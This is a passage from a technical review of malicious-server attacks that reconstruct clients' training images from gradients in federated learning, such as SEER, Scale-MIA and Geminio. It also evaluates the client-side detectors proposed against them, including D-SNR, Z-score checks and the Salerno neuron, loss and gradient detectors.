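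The tilted weights of Boenisch and colleagues are harder to see. The positive weights had to be about 30% smaller than the negative ones for handwritten digits, but only 5% smaller for CIFAR-10 photographs and 1% for ImageNet. With a difference of 5% or less, a plot of all the weights looks like the usual bell curve. Boenisch and colleagues add that a client can't know what untampered weights should look like, because it never sees the other clients' data and training involves a lot of randomness. A sudden drop in the model's accuracy is also weak evidence of tampering, since a client with unusual data may get poor results from an untampered model.

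Still, the published version has a regularity that such a plot doesn't show. Each neuron's positive weights are its negative weights with the sign flipped and the size slightly reduced, so every neuron's weights add up to nearly the same negative number. For a neuron with 3,072 inputs, weights with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a 5% reduction, the sum is about −31 and varies by less than 1 between neurons. The sums for ordinary random neurons would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 28, so a client that adds up each neuron's weights should notice the difference at once. A server could break the regularity by drawing the positive and negative weights separately, but the sums would still tend to be negative.

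### Asking whether one example dominates

Weight checks look for particular patterns, and a server may find a way to get the same effect without the pattern. Garov and colleagues therefore proposed a gradient check, the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio (D-SNR), which measures the effect itself. Before sending anything, the client computes the gradient of each example separately. Let gᵢ be the gradient of example i for the weights W of one layer, and ‖gᵢ‖ its length. Then

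D-SNR = max over W of [ maxᵢ ‖gᵢ‖ / (Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖ − maxᵢ ‖gᵢ‖) ]

The fraction is the length of the longest gradient divided by the sum of the lengths of the others. If four examples have gradients of length 1, 1, 1 and 1 in some layer, the fraction is 1/3. If the lengths are 30, 1, 1 and 1, the fraction is 30/3 = 10, and the batch gradient is almost a copy of the first example's gradient. The client calculates the fraction for every linear and convolutional layer and takes the largest value, because an attacker needs only one leaky layer. If the two sets of lengths came from two layers of the same model, its D-SNR would be 10.

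For a batch of B examples, the score can't fall below 1/(B − 1), which is 0.016 for a batch of 64 but 1 for a batch of two. Wang and Li treat a score of 1 as the threshold for a malicious model, so every batch of two would fail. Failing the check is a reasonable warning, since small batches do leak, but it is weak evidence that the server tampered with the model.

Computing a separate gradient for each example also takes more time and memory than ordinary training, but a client that uses DP-SGD has to do this anyway.

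D-SNR works well against the emptied final layer. In a test by Wang and Li, the attack raised a ResNet-18's score from 0.027 to infinity. Garov and colleagues also got infinity for every unmodified version of the attack, so they weakened it step by step to see whether a milder version could escape detection. They compared it with honest networks from various stages of training, on batches of 16, 32 and 64 small photographs. Once the attack was weak enough for its score to fall within the range of most honest networks, the other examples in the batch blurred the image and the reconstruction failed.

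Garov and colleagues ran a larger test, on 100 batches of 128 photographs, and got a less absolute result. The table shows how often the attack succeeded at each strength, and how often it succeeded without D-SNR or the filter check flagging it. A reconstruction above 19 decibels counts as a success.

| Strength setting | Successful | Successful and undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 77% | 4% |
| 100 | 63% | 8% |
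| 50 | 52% | 4% |
| 12.5 | 8% | 1% |

At the second-highest strength, about one in eight successful attacks went undetected, so the attack is a poor choice for a server that wants to stay hidden. But for a client that takes part only once, an 8% chance of having a photograph reconstructed without detection is not negligible.

### When an honest model fails the check

In the same experiments, some untampered networks also had high scores, for instance when they had overfitted (learned their training examples too closely). An overfitted network has almost no error on most examples, so their gradients are tiny, and a single example that it gets wrong can dominate the batch. If three gradients have length 0.01 and the fourth has length 0.5, the D-SNR is 16.7.

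Wen and colleagues had already looked at inspecting each example's gradient, and considered these false alarms a drawback. Garov and colleagues regard them as desirable, because the example is exposed whatever the server intended. They therefore treat a high score as a sign of vulnerability, not necessarily of malice.

This is the right interpretation for the client, since a passive server could exploit the leak just as well. However, the examples that dominate a batch tend to be the ones the model handles worst, and if clients skip those rounds, the model gets fewer chances to learn from them. A client also can't use a high score to prove misconduct to the operator or a regulator.

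### Leaks that D-SNR doesn't see

Wang and Li ran the added-layer attack on a ResNet-18 with 128 neurons in the new layer and calculated the D-SNR of each layer before and after the attack. The scores hardly changed and stayed close to 0. Wang and Li suggest that this may be because the attack extracts many examples at once, so no single example has to dominate the gradient, or because the calculation left out the inserted layer.

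The first explanation would be enough on its own. In the example with three photographs, all three contribute to the added layer's gradient, and the server separates them by comparing neurons within the layer. D-SNR uses only the total length of each photograph's gradient. If 64 photographs have gradients of similar length, the score is about 0.016, the lowest possible value for that batch size, even if the server can recover most of them exactly.

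Wang and Li write that D-SNR also misses the attack of Boenisch and colleagues, though they show measurements only for the added layer. The reasoning is similar, since different neurons isolate different examples. Calculating the score for each neuron instead of each layer would reveal the attack, because a neuron that responds to only one example has an infinite score. But it would also flag the ordinary random networks in which 4.4% of active neurons respond to only one example. Those networks do leak about a fifth of a batch, so flagging them would be justified, but a client that rejected every flagged model could hardly ever take part in training.

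A client might also test its update by trying to reconstruct its own data from it. Fowl and colleagues tried this with gradient matching on a model that contained their added layer, but it failed to find the leak that a simple subtraction reveals.

### Which check covers which attack

Clients need both weight checks and gradient checks, because each misses attacks that the other catches. In the table, the layer check compares the received model with the client's own definition, and the filter check looks for convolutions that copy their input.

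| Change to the model | Layer check | Filter check | Other traces in the weights | D-SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added layer near the input | Exposes it | Misses it | Repeated rows | Misses it |
| The same weights in an existing first layer | Misses it | Nothing to check | Repeated rows | Should miss it |
| Rarely responding neurons behind convolutions | Misses it | Exposes it | Slight tilt towards negative weights | Misses it, according to Wang and Li |
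| Rarely responding neurons in the first layer | Misses it | Nothing to check | Slight tilt towards negative weights | Misses it, according to Wang and Li |
| Emptied final layer | Misses it | Misses it | Rows of zeros | Exposes it, apart from some weakened versions |

The checks are weakest in the fourth row, which applies to models that begin with a linear layer, common for tabular data, and to text classifiers like the one from which Boenisch and colleagues extracted 65% of the reviews in a batch. Neither the layer check nor the filter check covers these models, and the only trace of the change is a small imbalance in the weights. Later detectors also examine the statistics of such layers. Clients training these models can rely more on averaging than on inspection if enough honest clients contribute to the same sum.

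## SEER, an attack trained to pass weight and gradient checks

The checks in the previous section work because earlier attackers set weights by hand or let one example dominate the gradient. Garov and colleagues, who designed the filter check and D-SNR, also built an attack that does neither. They presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 as SEER, short for secret embedding and reconstruction. SEER is strong evidence that a server can tamper with a model and still pass both kinds of check.

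In the earlier attacks, everything the server needs is in the gradient, so a client that examines its own gradient has as good a chance of noticing the leak as the server has of using it. SEER gives the server an advantage over the client by using a decoder that the server trains beforehand and never shares.

### A decoder that only the server has

The server first collects images that resemble the clients' and uses them to simulate a client. It also picks a secret property, such as being the brightest image in the batch. It then trains the shared model, which the clients will receive, together with a decoder, which turns a batch gradient into one image. Training continues until decoding recovers the image with the secret property and cancels out the others.

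The cancelling works because the decoder begins with a linear map d, which gives the same result whether it is applied before or after adding up:

d(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) = d(g₁) + d(g₂) + … + d(g_B)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of image i's loss. With batch normalisation, each gᵢ also depends on the other images, but the batch gradient is still their sum. If training has made all but one of the terms on the right nearly zero, the server is left with the contribution of a single image.

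Suppose three photographs have the gradients (3, 0, 3), (0, 3, 3) and (3, 3, 0). The gradients all have the same length, and their sum is (6, 6, 6). Adding the first two entries and subtracting the third gives 0 for each of the first two photographs and 6 for the third. A server that applies the same rule to the sum gets 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, which comes from the third photograph alone. A real decoder uses many such combinations to rebuild a whole image.

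A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its gradient has many entries from which to form these combinations. Garov and colleagues used a random 1.6% of the entries for small photographs and 3% for larger ones, and still recovered good copies. Withholding a random part of the gradient would therefore give a client little protection, at least against a server that had prepared for it.

### Why both kinds of check miss it

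SEER's weights come from training, as an ordinary model's do, but with a different objective. The model therefore has none of the copying filters, repeated rows or rows of zeros that reveal other attacks. This is why the four SEER models in the filter test scored no higher than 0.3, like the untampered models.

D-SNR compares the lengths of the examples' gradients, but SEER singles out an image by the direction of its gradient. In the example with three photographs, the D-SNR score is 1/2, the lowest possible for a batch of three. The client could compute every gradient separately and still see nothing odd, because it doesn't know which combination of entries the server will use.

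Garov and colleagues found that SEER models had D-SNR scores in the same range as those of honest models. To show that a low score doesn't rule out a leak, they took a dark photograph of a car and repeatedly drew the other 63 images in the batch at random until the score fell between 0.62 and 0.72. SEER recovered the car. They chose that batch for its score, so the result shows only that such a leak is possible.

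In the larger comparison, on 100 batches of 128 small photographs, SEER recovered an image from 90% of the batches, and neither check flagged any of them. At most 8% of attempts with the method of Wen and colleagues succeeded undetected. LOKI recovered images from all 100 batches, but the filter check exposed it every time. All the images in a batch belonged to one class, which suited the method of Wen and colleagues but differed from the batches SEER was trained on.

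"Undetected" here means only that SEER passed two checks designed for older attacks, with the D-SNR alarm set at 5. Other checks might catch it.

### One image from each batch

In all the experiments, the model was a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation, and clients sent the gradient of a single step (FedSGD). The attacker trained on the public training images and attacked batches drawn from the test images. Garov and colleagues again counted a reconstruction above 19 decibels as a success. The table shows the share of batches with a successful reconstruction, for two sets of 32 × 32 photographs and two secret properties.

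| Images in the batch | CIFAR-10, brightest | CIFAR-10, reddest | CIFAR-100, brightest | CIFAR-100, reddest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 89.4% | 87.3% | 95.6% | 97.1% |
| 128 | 94.2% | 93.5% | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| 256 | 93.5% | 94.7% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| 512 | 87.8% | 94.4% | 95.0% | 98.6% |

The success rates are percentages of batches, not of images. SEER targets one image per batch, so a success rate of 98.6% with 512 images means the server gets about 0.2% of the data in a round. But the other 511 images give almost no protection to the person in the recovered photograph. Averaged over all batches, including the failures, the scores ranged from 23.2 to 30.8 decibels.

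On full-sized ImageNet photographs in batches of 64, the attack succeeded in 82.1% of batches, and its copies averaged 21.9 decibels. Garov and colleagues report that the copies were detailed enough to identify individual people. Huang and colleagues had found that passive gradient matching fails on even a single photograph of this size when the attacker has no inside information.

The server must prepare a separate model for each property and batch size. On one data-centre graphics processor, this took up to seven days for the small photographs and 14 days for ImageNet. The attack then takes less than two seconds per batch of small photographs. The server doesn't need to know the exact batch size. A model trained for batches of 128 still worked on 86.3% of batches of 192 and 67.5% of batches of 256. It did worse on smaller batches, working on 42.0% of batches of 64, mostly because the decoder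 filtered out every image.

The server doesn't need much data, or data very similar to the clients'. With only 2,500 training images, SEER still succeeded on 80.6% of batches. A model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles recovered images from 98.0% of batches of skin-lesion photographs, after an automatic colour correction. These results weaken the usual objection that attackers lack suitable data, at least for small photographs. Skewed client data also made little difference, with a success rate of 93.9% when most of a client's images came from a few classes.

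The attacker can pick out an image by almost any property, so a client can't protect itself by leaving out its brightest photograph. Garov and colleagues tried nine properties, including the strongest vertical edges and the response to a random filter, which no client could guess. The success rate ranged from 80.1% for horizontal edges to 97.5% for the random filter.

### The odds of isolating one image

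SEER succeeds so often because of batch normalisation. Without it, a server has to use a fixed property, such as brightness above a set level. If a share p of all images has the property, a batch of B images contains exactly one of them with probability

B · p · (1 − p)^(B−1)

The chance that exactly one image in a batch of B has the property is highest when p, the chance that any given image has it, is 1/B. It then equals (1 − 1/B)^(B−1), which is 50% for a batch of two, 38.7% for ten and 37.1% for 64. As batches grow, it falls towards 1/e, about 36.8%, but never below it. Wen and colleagues showed that no fixed level does better than one that makes p equal to 1/B.

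The level depends on the batch size. If the server sets it for 64 images and the client uses 128, the odds fall to 27%.

Batch normalisation lets the model respond to an image's rank within its batch. Suppose one batch has images of brightness 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and another has 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. A fixed threshold of 0.5 picks out no image in the first batch and all three in the second. Subtracting each batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns both batches into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so a threshold of 1 picks out only the brightest image in each. Barring ties, every batch has one brightest image, so the chance of isolating a single image can approach 100%. Garov and colleagues isolated a single image more than 90% of the time, even in batches of 512.

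In 2021, Huang and colleagues recommended keeping batch normalisation but not sending its statistics to the server. SEER needs the batch normalisation layers but never uses those statistics, so a client that follows the advice is safer from a passive server but still exposed to one that uses SEER.

### Several clients in one sum

Secure aggregation makes SEER's task harder because each client normalises its own batch. If the model singled out the brightest image in every batch, the sum over eight clients would blend eight such images. The server therefore needs a property that only one image among all the clients has. Garov and colleagues used a brightness threshold relative to each client's own batch, chosen to maximise the chance that only one client has an image beyond it. That chance is again close to 1/e.

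"Hiding in Plain Sight" reports tests of SEER on CIFAR-10 with four and eight clients and 64 to 512 images in total. SEER recovered an image in 40.6% to 61.3% of rounds. These rates are above 1/e (about 36.8%), which the paper suggests may be because the model had partly learned to attack each client separately.

Most of the drop in success rate comes from giving up the ranking within a batch. With 128 images from one client, the ranking version succeeded 94.2% of the time and the version for secure aggregation 54.4%. The second rate fell to 44.2% when the same number of images was divided among four clients, and to 40.6% with eight. Eight clients is a very small round for a phone company, and there are no results for hundreds of clients, but a group of hospitals may well be that small.

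### Clipping and noise

Garov and colleagues also clipped the gradients and added Gaussian noise, as DP-SGD does. They adapted the attack by estimating how much each layer's gradient had been clipped and scaling it back up. Clipping alone greatly reduced the success rate only when it was severe. The rate was 93.5% without clipping, 92.6% with a clipping length of 3, and 36.2% with a length of 1. They then kept the length at 3 and added noise, given here as a multiple of that length.

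| Noise | Batches with a successful reconstruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% |
| 0.001 | 92.4% |
| 0.005 | 84.0% |
| 0.007 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0% |

They concluded that differential privacy needs too much noise to be practical against SEER, but the table doesn't support that. As they describe it, they add the noise to each example's gradient, so a setting of 0.01 amounts to about 0.11 on the sum over 128 examples. Even if they had added it to the batch average, it would amount to 1.28, close to the 1 used in the earlier DP-SGD example, which had an ε of about 3.4. The noise that stopped SEER completely is therefore no more than private training commonly uses. They also didn't measure how the noise affected the model's accuracy, which determines whether a defence is practical.

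DP-SGD is incompatible with batch normalisation, so the test also isn't strictly a test of differential privacy. A client that really used DP-SGD would have to remove the batch normalisation layers, and SEER would lose its ranking.

### Models without batch normalisation

Wang and Li (2025) argue that SEER poses little threat to real systems, partly because it depends on batch normalisation, which they say the field has been moving away from since about 2016. Transformers use layer normalisation, and some image networks use group normalisation. Both rescale each example by its own values, so no example affects another. They add that batch normalisation is poorly suited to federated learning because clients with different data compute different statistics, and combining their models can then lower accuracy.

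This is a good reason to choose another kind of normalisation. Wang and Li also claim that the change makes SEER ineffective against most current networks, but their own reasoning doesn't support this. They say that without batch normalisation, the probability of isolating an image returns to 1/e, or about 37% per round. That is well below 90%, but still too high to count as protection. If the server could repeat the attack with those odds over ten independent rounds, it would have a 99% chance of isolating at least one image.

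Whether SEER could reach those odds on such a network is unknown. Wang and Li did not run SEER, and the original experiments all used the same type of ResNet. Even if SEER isolated an image, the model would still have to encode that image in its gradient well enough for the decoder to rebuild it.

A client that replaces batch normalisation to stop SEER may make gradient matching easier, because batch normalisation in training mode hindered the passive attacks that Valadi and colleagues tested. Replacing it still seems worthwhile for large images and ordinary batches, because passive attacks rarely succeed there anyway.

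### Local training after the tampering

The other objection is that ordinary training under FedAvg overwrites SEER's tampering. SEER's weights are set for reconstruction, but the client trains them to classify images. Wang and Li argue that each local step therefore moves the weights away from the values the decoder depends on. They call this an "insurmountable barrier" for attacks like SEER.

In the SEER experiments, Garov and colleagues let eight clients train the tampered model with FedSGD for some rounds before using the decoder. The clients trained with a low learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 128.

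| Rounds of training before the attack | Successful batches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% |
| 1 | 94.6% |
| 2 | 94.4% |
| 3 | 89.2% |
| 4 | 25.8% |
| 5 | 6.1% |

The collapse after the third round supports the view that the decoder depends on particular weights. A single round at five times the learning rate reduced success much less, to 91.4%. Garov and colleagues thought retraining the decoder at each round would help, but didn't try it.

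However, the experiment doesn't test FedAvg. In each case the server waited for some rounds and then decoded a fresh gradient, computed at weights that had already changed. In FedAvg, a client that takes five local steps sends the sum of five gradients. It computes the first at exactly the weights the server sent, and the later steps don't remove that gradient from the sum.

Local steps should hinder SEER for another reason. The decoder for small photographs is linear throughout, so it would turn the sum of several steps into a blend of several images, one from each batch. The server faced the same problem with several clients, and might solve it the same way, by using a property that only one image has across all the steps. If the weights hardly change in the first two or three steps, as the table suggests they may at a low learning rate, SEER could plausibly still work. It seems much less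 likely to work over the 240 steps of a client that goes through its data 20 times. Neither group measured this, so it is reasonable but unproven that a hospital would be better protected by taking many local steps.

Wang and Li also identify a side effect that the server can't easily avoid. A model tuned for reconstruction performs badly at its official task, so the client's loss should be unusually high when it starts training. Garov and colleagues had considered this and doubted that it would help, because losses vary a lot between clients and the attack needs only one round. If that is the first round, a high loss wouldn't look suspicious, since every model performs badly at that stage.

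### The Z-score detector

Wang and Li built a detector intended to cover all known attacks by malicious servers, including SEER. When a model arrives, the client takes five practice training steps on 128 of its own examples, without sending anything to the server. During these steps, it records the mean, standard deviation and largest absolute value of the numbers in selected layers. These are the first and last linear layers, the first convolution, up to three batch normalisation layers and, in transformers, the first and last attention layers. For most of these layers, the numbers are the weights and biases, but for batch normalisation they are the layer's outputs, chosen specifically to catch SEER.

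Each new reading x becomes a Z-score,

Z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the earlier readings. If a layer's average weight was 0.10, 0.11 and 0.09 and then jumps to 0.15, the Z-score is about 6. If the earlier readings were 0.1000, 0.1001 and 0.0999, the same jump scores about 600. If any score passes a set threshold, the client sits out the round.

The warm-up took 0.72 to 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, so these times are a poor guide to how long it would take on a phone.

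In an untampered ResNet-18, the highest scores rose during training and peaked just below 4,000. Large scores are unsurprising because a few nearly identical readings have a tiny standard deviation. Wang and Li don't give a threshold, but it would have to be above those peaks to avoid false alarms.

They report detection results for one attack, the emptied final layer of Wen and colleagues. After a single warm-up step, the highest scores were:

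| Layer | Highest Z-score under the attack |
|---|---|
| First convolution, weights | 48 |
| Final linear layer, weights | 487,000 |
| Final linear layer, biases | 97.5 billion |
| Batch normalisation, outputs | 20 |

The linear layer's reading clearly shows the attack, but D-SNR already detected this attack, so the result doesn't extend what a client can detect. The batch normalisation readings, which are meant to detect SEER, stayed at 20 or below. This attack doesn't tamper with those layers, so the low readings aren't a failure, but the part of the detector aimed at SEER still has no positive result.

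The appendix explains which layers four earlier attacks alter, including one on transformers, but contains no experiment on SEER. Wang and Li expect SEER to cause abnormal outputs that become clearer over the five steps. This is plausible because the client's training and the server's aims favour different weights. But an honest model's scores also rise over the warm-up. In their example, the score of one batch normalisation layer stayed near 0 for four steps and reached 9.44 on the fifth. To work against SEER, the detector needs a threshold that separates SEER's scores from an honest model's, and nobody knows whether one exists.

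The claim that the detector defends against "the full spectrum of known gradient leakage attacks" therefore goes well beyond the measurements. Carletti and colleagues describe this work on SEER as mainly theoretical and object to the fixed list of layers, which a server could avoid. They ran SEER against their own detector, which compares each model with the client's previous one.

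## Client-side detectors tested on four attacks said to be stealthy

Carletti and colleagues of the University of Salerno published that detector in November 2025, along with two others. They tested all three on SEER and three other attacks that their designers had described as hard to detect. The detectors flagged every tampered model in every setting. How much this helps a client depends on how many honest models they also flagged and on what a server could do once it knew the checks.

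### What each attack leaves behind

Clients can recognise the layer added by Fowl and colleagues because it changes the model's design. *Scale-MIA* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using linear layers already at the end of the model. The server sets up one of these like the added layer, with identical weights and different thresholds. This recovers only a processed summary of each image, so the server trains a decoder beforehand to turn the summaries back into images. For CIFAR-10, 500 images were enough to train the decoder, but a decoder trained on butterflies did much worse on frogs. Scale-MIA works on securely aggregated sums, but it needs two linear layers in a row, which some ResNets and vision transformers lack. It leaves a trace in the model, a layer whose neurons all have the same weights.

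*Maximum Knowledge Orthogonality Reconstruction with Gradients in Federated Learning* (Wang, Velipasalar and Gursoy, 2023) arranges neurons in pairs instead. If one neuron has the weights (1, 2), its partner might have (−2, −4), with the bias also multiplied by −2. Almost any input then activates exactly one of the two. The server sets the later layers so that each pair serves one class, and can recover any example that is alone in its class. If 100 examples are spread at random over 100 classes, about 37 will be alone in their class. The server also alters the convolution filters to preserve detail, so it needs no decoder or auxiliary data.

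Wang and colleagues designed this attack to pass simple checks for an oversized linear layer, for layers made mostly of zeros, and for a gradient dominated by a few examples. It still leaves one trace, the fixed proportion between partners.

*Geminio* (Shan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lets the server describe its target in words, such as by asking "any weapon?" about the photographs on someone's phone. The server scores a set of public pictures against the query with a model that links text to images. It then uses the scores to train a second model that has a large loss on matching pictures and almost none on the rest. It sends this second model only to the victim and trains a normal one with the other clients. Since examples with larger losses generally have larger gradients, the matching photographs dominate the victim's update, and ordinary gradient matching can reconstruct them. The attack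 leaves a trace on the victim's device, where a few examples have very high losses.

D-SNR should detect when a single photograph matches the query and dominates the batch, but if five match equally well, the score is only about 0.25. Carletti and colleagues consider D-SNR inadequate against all four attacks. They found that SEER shrinks the gradients overall, which D-SNR can't detect because it compares the examples only with one another.

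### Comparing neurons within a layer

The first detector examines every linear layer of the received model before training starts. It calculates four quantities, and any one of them can lead the client to reject the model.

Neuron diversity is the average distance between the weights of two neurons:

D = average over i ≠ j of ‖Wᵢ − Wⱼ‖

The pairwise distances between neurons with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 1.41, 1 and 1, so D is 1.14. For three copies of one neuron, D is 0. With the standard settings, the detector rejects a layer if its D is below 0.001.

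The rank ratio R is the number of independent rows in the layer's table of weights, divided by the largest number a table of that size could have. Two neurons with weights (1, 2) and (−2, −4) have a high diversity because they are 6.7 apart. But the second row is −2 times the first, so R is 1/2, which is below the standard threshold of 0.8.

For the weight entropy, the client sorts the weights into bins and calculates

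H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of weights in bin i. H is 0 if all the weights fall into one bin and 3 if they spread evenly over eight, and 3 is the standard threshold. Low entropy suggests that somebody filled the layer with a few chosen values.

The last quantity concerns the biases. Attacks that separate examples by thresholds give the neurons steadily changing biases, so the detector flags biases that are in perfect order or evenly spaced. The printed formula tests only for ascending order, but the same paper describes Scale-MIA's biases as descending. Testing both directions would fix this. A server can defeat the order test by shuffling the neurons, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged if it shuffles the next layer to match, but shuffling doesn't affect diversity or rank.

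Copied neurons clearly fail these tests, but paired neurons may pass. Wang and colleagues pair only two neurons per class, and one of the networks in the Salerno tests was LeNet-5, which usually has 120 neurons in its first linear layer. With ten classes, the attack pairs 20 of them, which leaves 110 independent rows and a passing R of 0.92. Carletti and colleagues describe the attack as pairing every neuron, which would give an R of 0.5. They ran the attack's published code and detected it every time, but they used all three detectors together and don't report which one detected it, so it may have been the loss detector.

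### Comparing the model with an earlier one

For the other two detectors, each client keeps a copy of the model as it stood after the client's own training in the last round it joined. When a new model arrives, the client calculates the loss of each of its examples under both. With the standard settings, the loss detector looks for four signs:

- The largest loss is above 10 and more than ten times the old largest loss.
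- More than 10% of the examples have a loss above the old mean plus three standard deviations.
- The 95th percentile of the losses has more than tripled.
- The standard deviation divided by the mean has grown more than 1.5 times.

The client skips the round if it finds at least two signs. Suppose a client has 100 examples, and their losses under the old model had a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a maximum of 1.2. Geminio's model gives four matching photographs a loss of 15 and the other 96 a loss of 0.1. The second and third signs are absent because only 4% of the examples are affected. But the largest loss is 12.5 times the old maximum, and the ratio of standard deviation to mean has risen from 0.4 to about 4.2, so the client refuses to train.

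The gradient detector compares the lengths of the examples' gradients. It looks for three signs: the mean length drops by more than half, the standard deviation of the lengths drops by more than a fifth, and the new mean is below a tenth of the old one. Again, any two signs are enough to trigger the detector.

Suppose three examples have gradients of length 4, 6 and 8 under the old model, and of length 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 under SEER's. The D-SNR is 0.8 for the old gradients and 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, for the new ones, so neither set looks suspicious, but the mean length has fallen by 92%. The client couldn't tell from the new gradients alone that a mean of 0.5 is unusual, because gradient lengths vary widely between honest networks. The earlier model provides a baseline for this network and this data.

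Comparing each client with its own past also removes much of the variation between clients that made Garov and colleagues doubt the value of checking losses. When Carletti and colleagues had the server switch to a SEER or Geminio model at round 150, accuracy on the victim's own 64 examples fell sharply.

### Tests with 10 and 100 clients

Some tests simulated 10 clients over 200 rounds, roughly the situation of a group of hospitals, and others simulated 100 clients over 100 rounds. They used five datasets of small images and gave each client a different mix of classes. The server was honest except in a few rounds early, midway and late in training, when it sent a tampered model to its victims, a fifth of the clients. Carletti and colleagues ran each attack with its designers' own code and settings, and repeated each of the 22 combinations ten times. They also varied SEER's secret property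 and Geminio's query.

The true positive rate was 1.000 in all 22 settings. If each run with ten clients had two victims and four attack rounds, that makes 80 attacks per setting, and a detector that really missed 4% of attacks could still catch 80 in a row by luck. The more informative figures are the false positive rates:

| Attack in the test | Images | 10 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
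| Scale-MIA | CIFAR-10 | 0.339 | 0.001 |
| Scale-MIA | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.243 | 0.001 |
| Scale-MIA | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Paired weights | Fashion-MNIST | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Paired weights | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| SEER | CIFAR-10 | 0.073 | 0.009 |
| SEER | CIFAR-100 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| SEER | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Geminio | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.000 | 0.000 |

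The loss detector caused most of the false alarms in the two worst settings. One likely reason is that three of its four signs are relative, with no minimum. If a well-trained model's losses on a client's data rise from about 0.001 to 0.01, the model is still excellent, but the second and third signs are present.

Under stricter conditions for raising an alarm, which the paper calls conservative, the two highest false positive rates fell to 0.041 and 0.037, and the true positive rate stayed close to 1. That suggests these attacks are so conspicuous that a client can be slower to raise an alarm and still miss few of them. Across 30 groups of thresholds, the lowest area under the curve (AUC) was 0.974. The AUC is the probability that a random attack round looks more suspicious than a random honest one.

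It is hard to predict which projects will have many false alarms. The worst setting and one of the SEER tests both used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and ten clients, yet their false positive rates were 0.339 and 0.073. False alarms come from honest rounds, so the type of attack can't explain the gap directly. Differences in how the clients trained probably matter, and the rate also varied widely between runs. In a smaller set of tests with evenly distributed data, Geminio's setting on Tiny-ImageNet with ten clients had a rate of 0.228, compared with 0.000 for uneven data. A new project would therefore have to measure its own rate over rounds it has some other reason to trust.

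### How many alarms are true

A client that receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the server has attacked. That depends on how often servers attack as well as on the detector. If p is the share of rounds with an attack, the share of alarms that are true is

TPR · p / (TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose a hospital takes part in 200 rounds and the server tampers with one of them. A detector that never misses an attack then gives these results:

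| False positive rate | False alarms in 199 honest rounds | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.339 | 67 | 1.5% |
| 0.073 | 15 | 6% |
| 0.041 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 83% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.339, the hospital would skip a third of the training and have no grounds for accusing anyone. At 0.041, it would miss eight of 199 honest rounds, a small loss for avoiding the attack, though any single alarm would still probably be false. In 18 of the 22 settings, the rate was below 0.005, so at least half of the alarms would be true.

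These shares depend on how often the server attacks. If it attacked in ten of the 200 rounds, 56% of the alarms would be true at a false-alarm rate of 0.041. Phones have a different problem, because each takes part rarely but there are many of them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001, a round with 10,000 phones produces about ten false alarms. A single victim's true alarm wouldn't stand out among them, though the victim would still be right to withhold its update.

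### Missed rounds and first rounds

A client that has not taken part for some time compares the new model with an old one, so honest training alone could produce a large difference. Carletti and colleagues tested this case for SEER and Geminio on Tiny-ImageNet, with 30% of the clients taking part in each round. With ten clients, the detection AUC was 0.989 for SEER and 0.991 for Geminio. With 100 clients, it was 0.999 for both.

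Those are good results, but an AUC doesn't measure how many false alarms a client will get with the thresholds it uses. In the setting with an AUC of 0.974, standard thresholds flagged a third of the honest rounds. The tests also didn't cover a phone that returns after several months.

A client that has never taken part has no earlier model to compare with the one it receives. The Salerno group has such a client use a freshly initialised model instead or, if the project starts from a public model, that public model. Their tests with 30% participation included clients like this.

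Shi and colleagues advise attacking in the first rounds, because an untrained model can contain arbitrary patterns and its large gradients help the reconstruction. Attacking this early weakens the loss detector, since an untrained model performs badly anyway. It doesn't hide copied neurons, because ordinary random weights practically never produce them. In the first round, the bias check as written would flag honest models whose biases all start at zero, as they do in many networks, because a row of zeros is evenly spaced.

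The simplest way to protect a first round is to stop the server from choosing the starting model. If the clients supply that model or agree on a public one, any substitution is obvious.

### What the checks cost the client

Carletti and colleagues call their detectors lightweight, and measured them on a data-centre graphics processor. These are the average times in seconds per round, on Tiny-ImageNet:

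| Detector | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | Small convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons within a layer | 0.16 | 0.16 | 2.10 |
| Losses | 1.39 | 3.10 | 13.84 |
| Gradient lengths | 10.53 | 18.87 | 16.12 |

The first detector's running time depends on the size of the linear layers, so the small network takes longest. The other two process all the client's examples under two models, and the third also computes a separate gradient for each example. A hospital can spare 12 to 32 seconds per round. A phone's processor is far slower, and the client must also store a second copy of the model. Running only the first two detectors would be much faster for a ResNet, but would leave out the check designed for SEER.

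### A server that knows the thresholds

None of the four attacks was designed with these detectors in mind, and Carletti and colleagues didn't modify them to evade detection. The perfect detection rate therefore applies only to the published attacks, and the early results for gradient perturbation were limited in the same way. They acknowledge that future attackers will have to keep a tampered model's behaviour consistent with the previous model's. Shan and colleagues write that an attacker could harden Geminio against clients who inspect their losses.

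The standard thresholds could miss a modified version of the Geminio example. Suppose the four matching photographs had a loss of 5 instead of 15, and the others 0.01 instead of 0.1. The largest loss would be below 10, so only the fourth sign would be present and the client would raise no alarm. If the gradient lengths were proportional to the losses, their mean would fall by 58% but their spread would grow, so the gradient detector would also find just one sign. D-SNR would be about 0.3. The four photographs would still account for 95% of the total gradient length. Nobody has tried to train a model that behaves this precisely on data the server has never seen, so it is unclear whether a server could do it.

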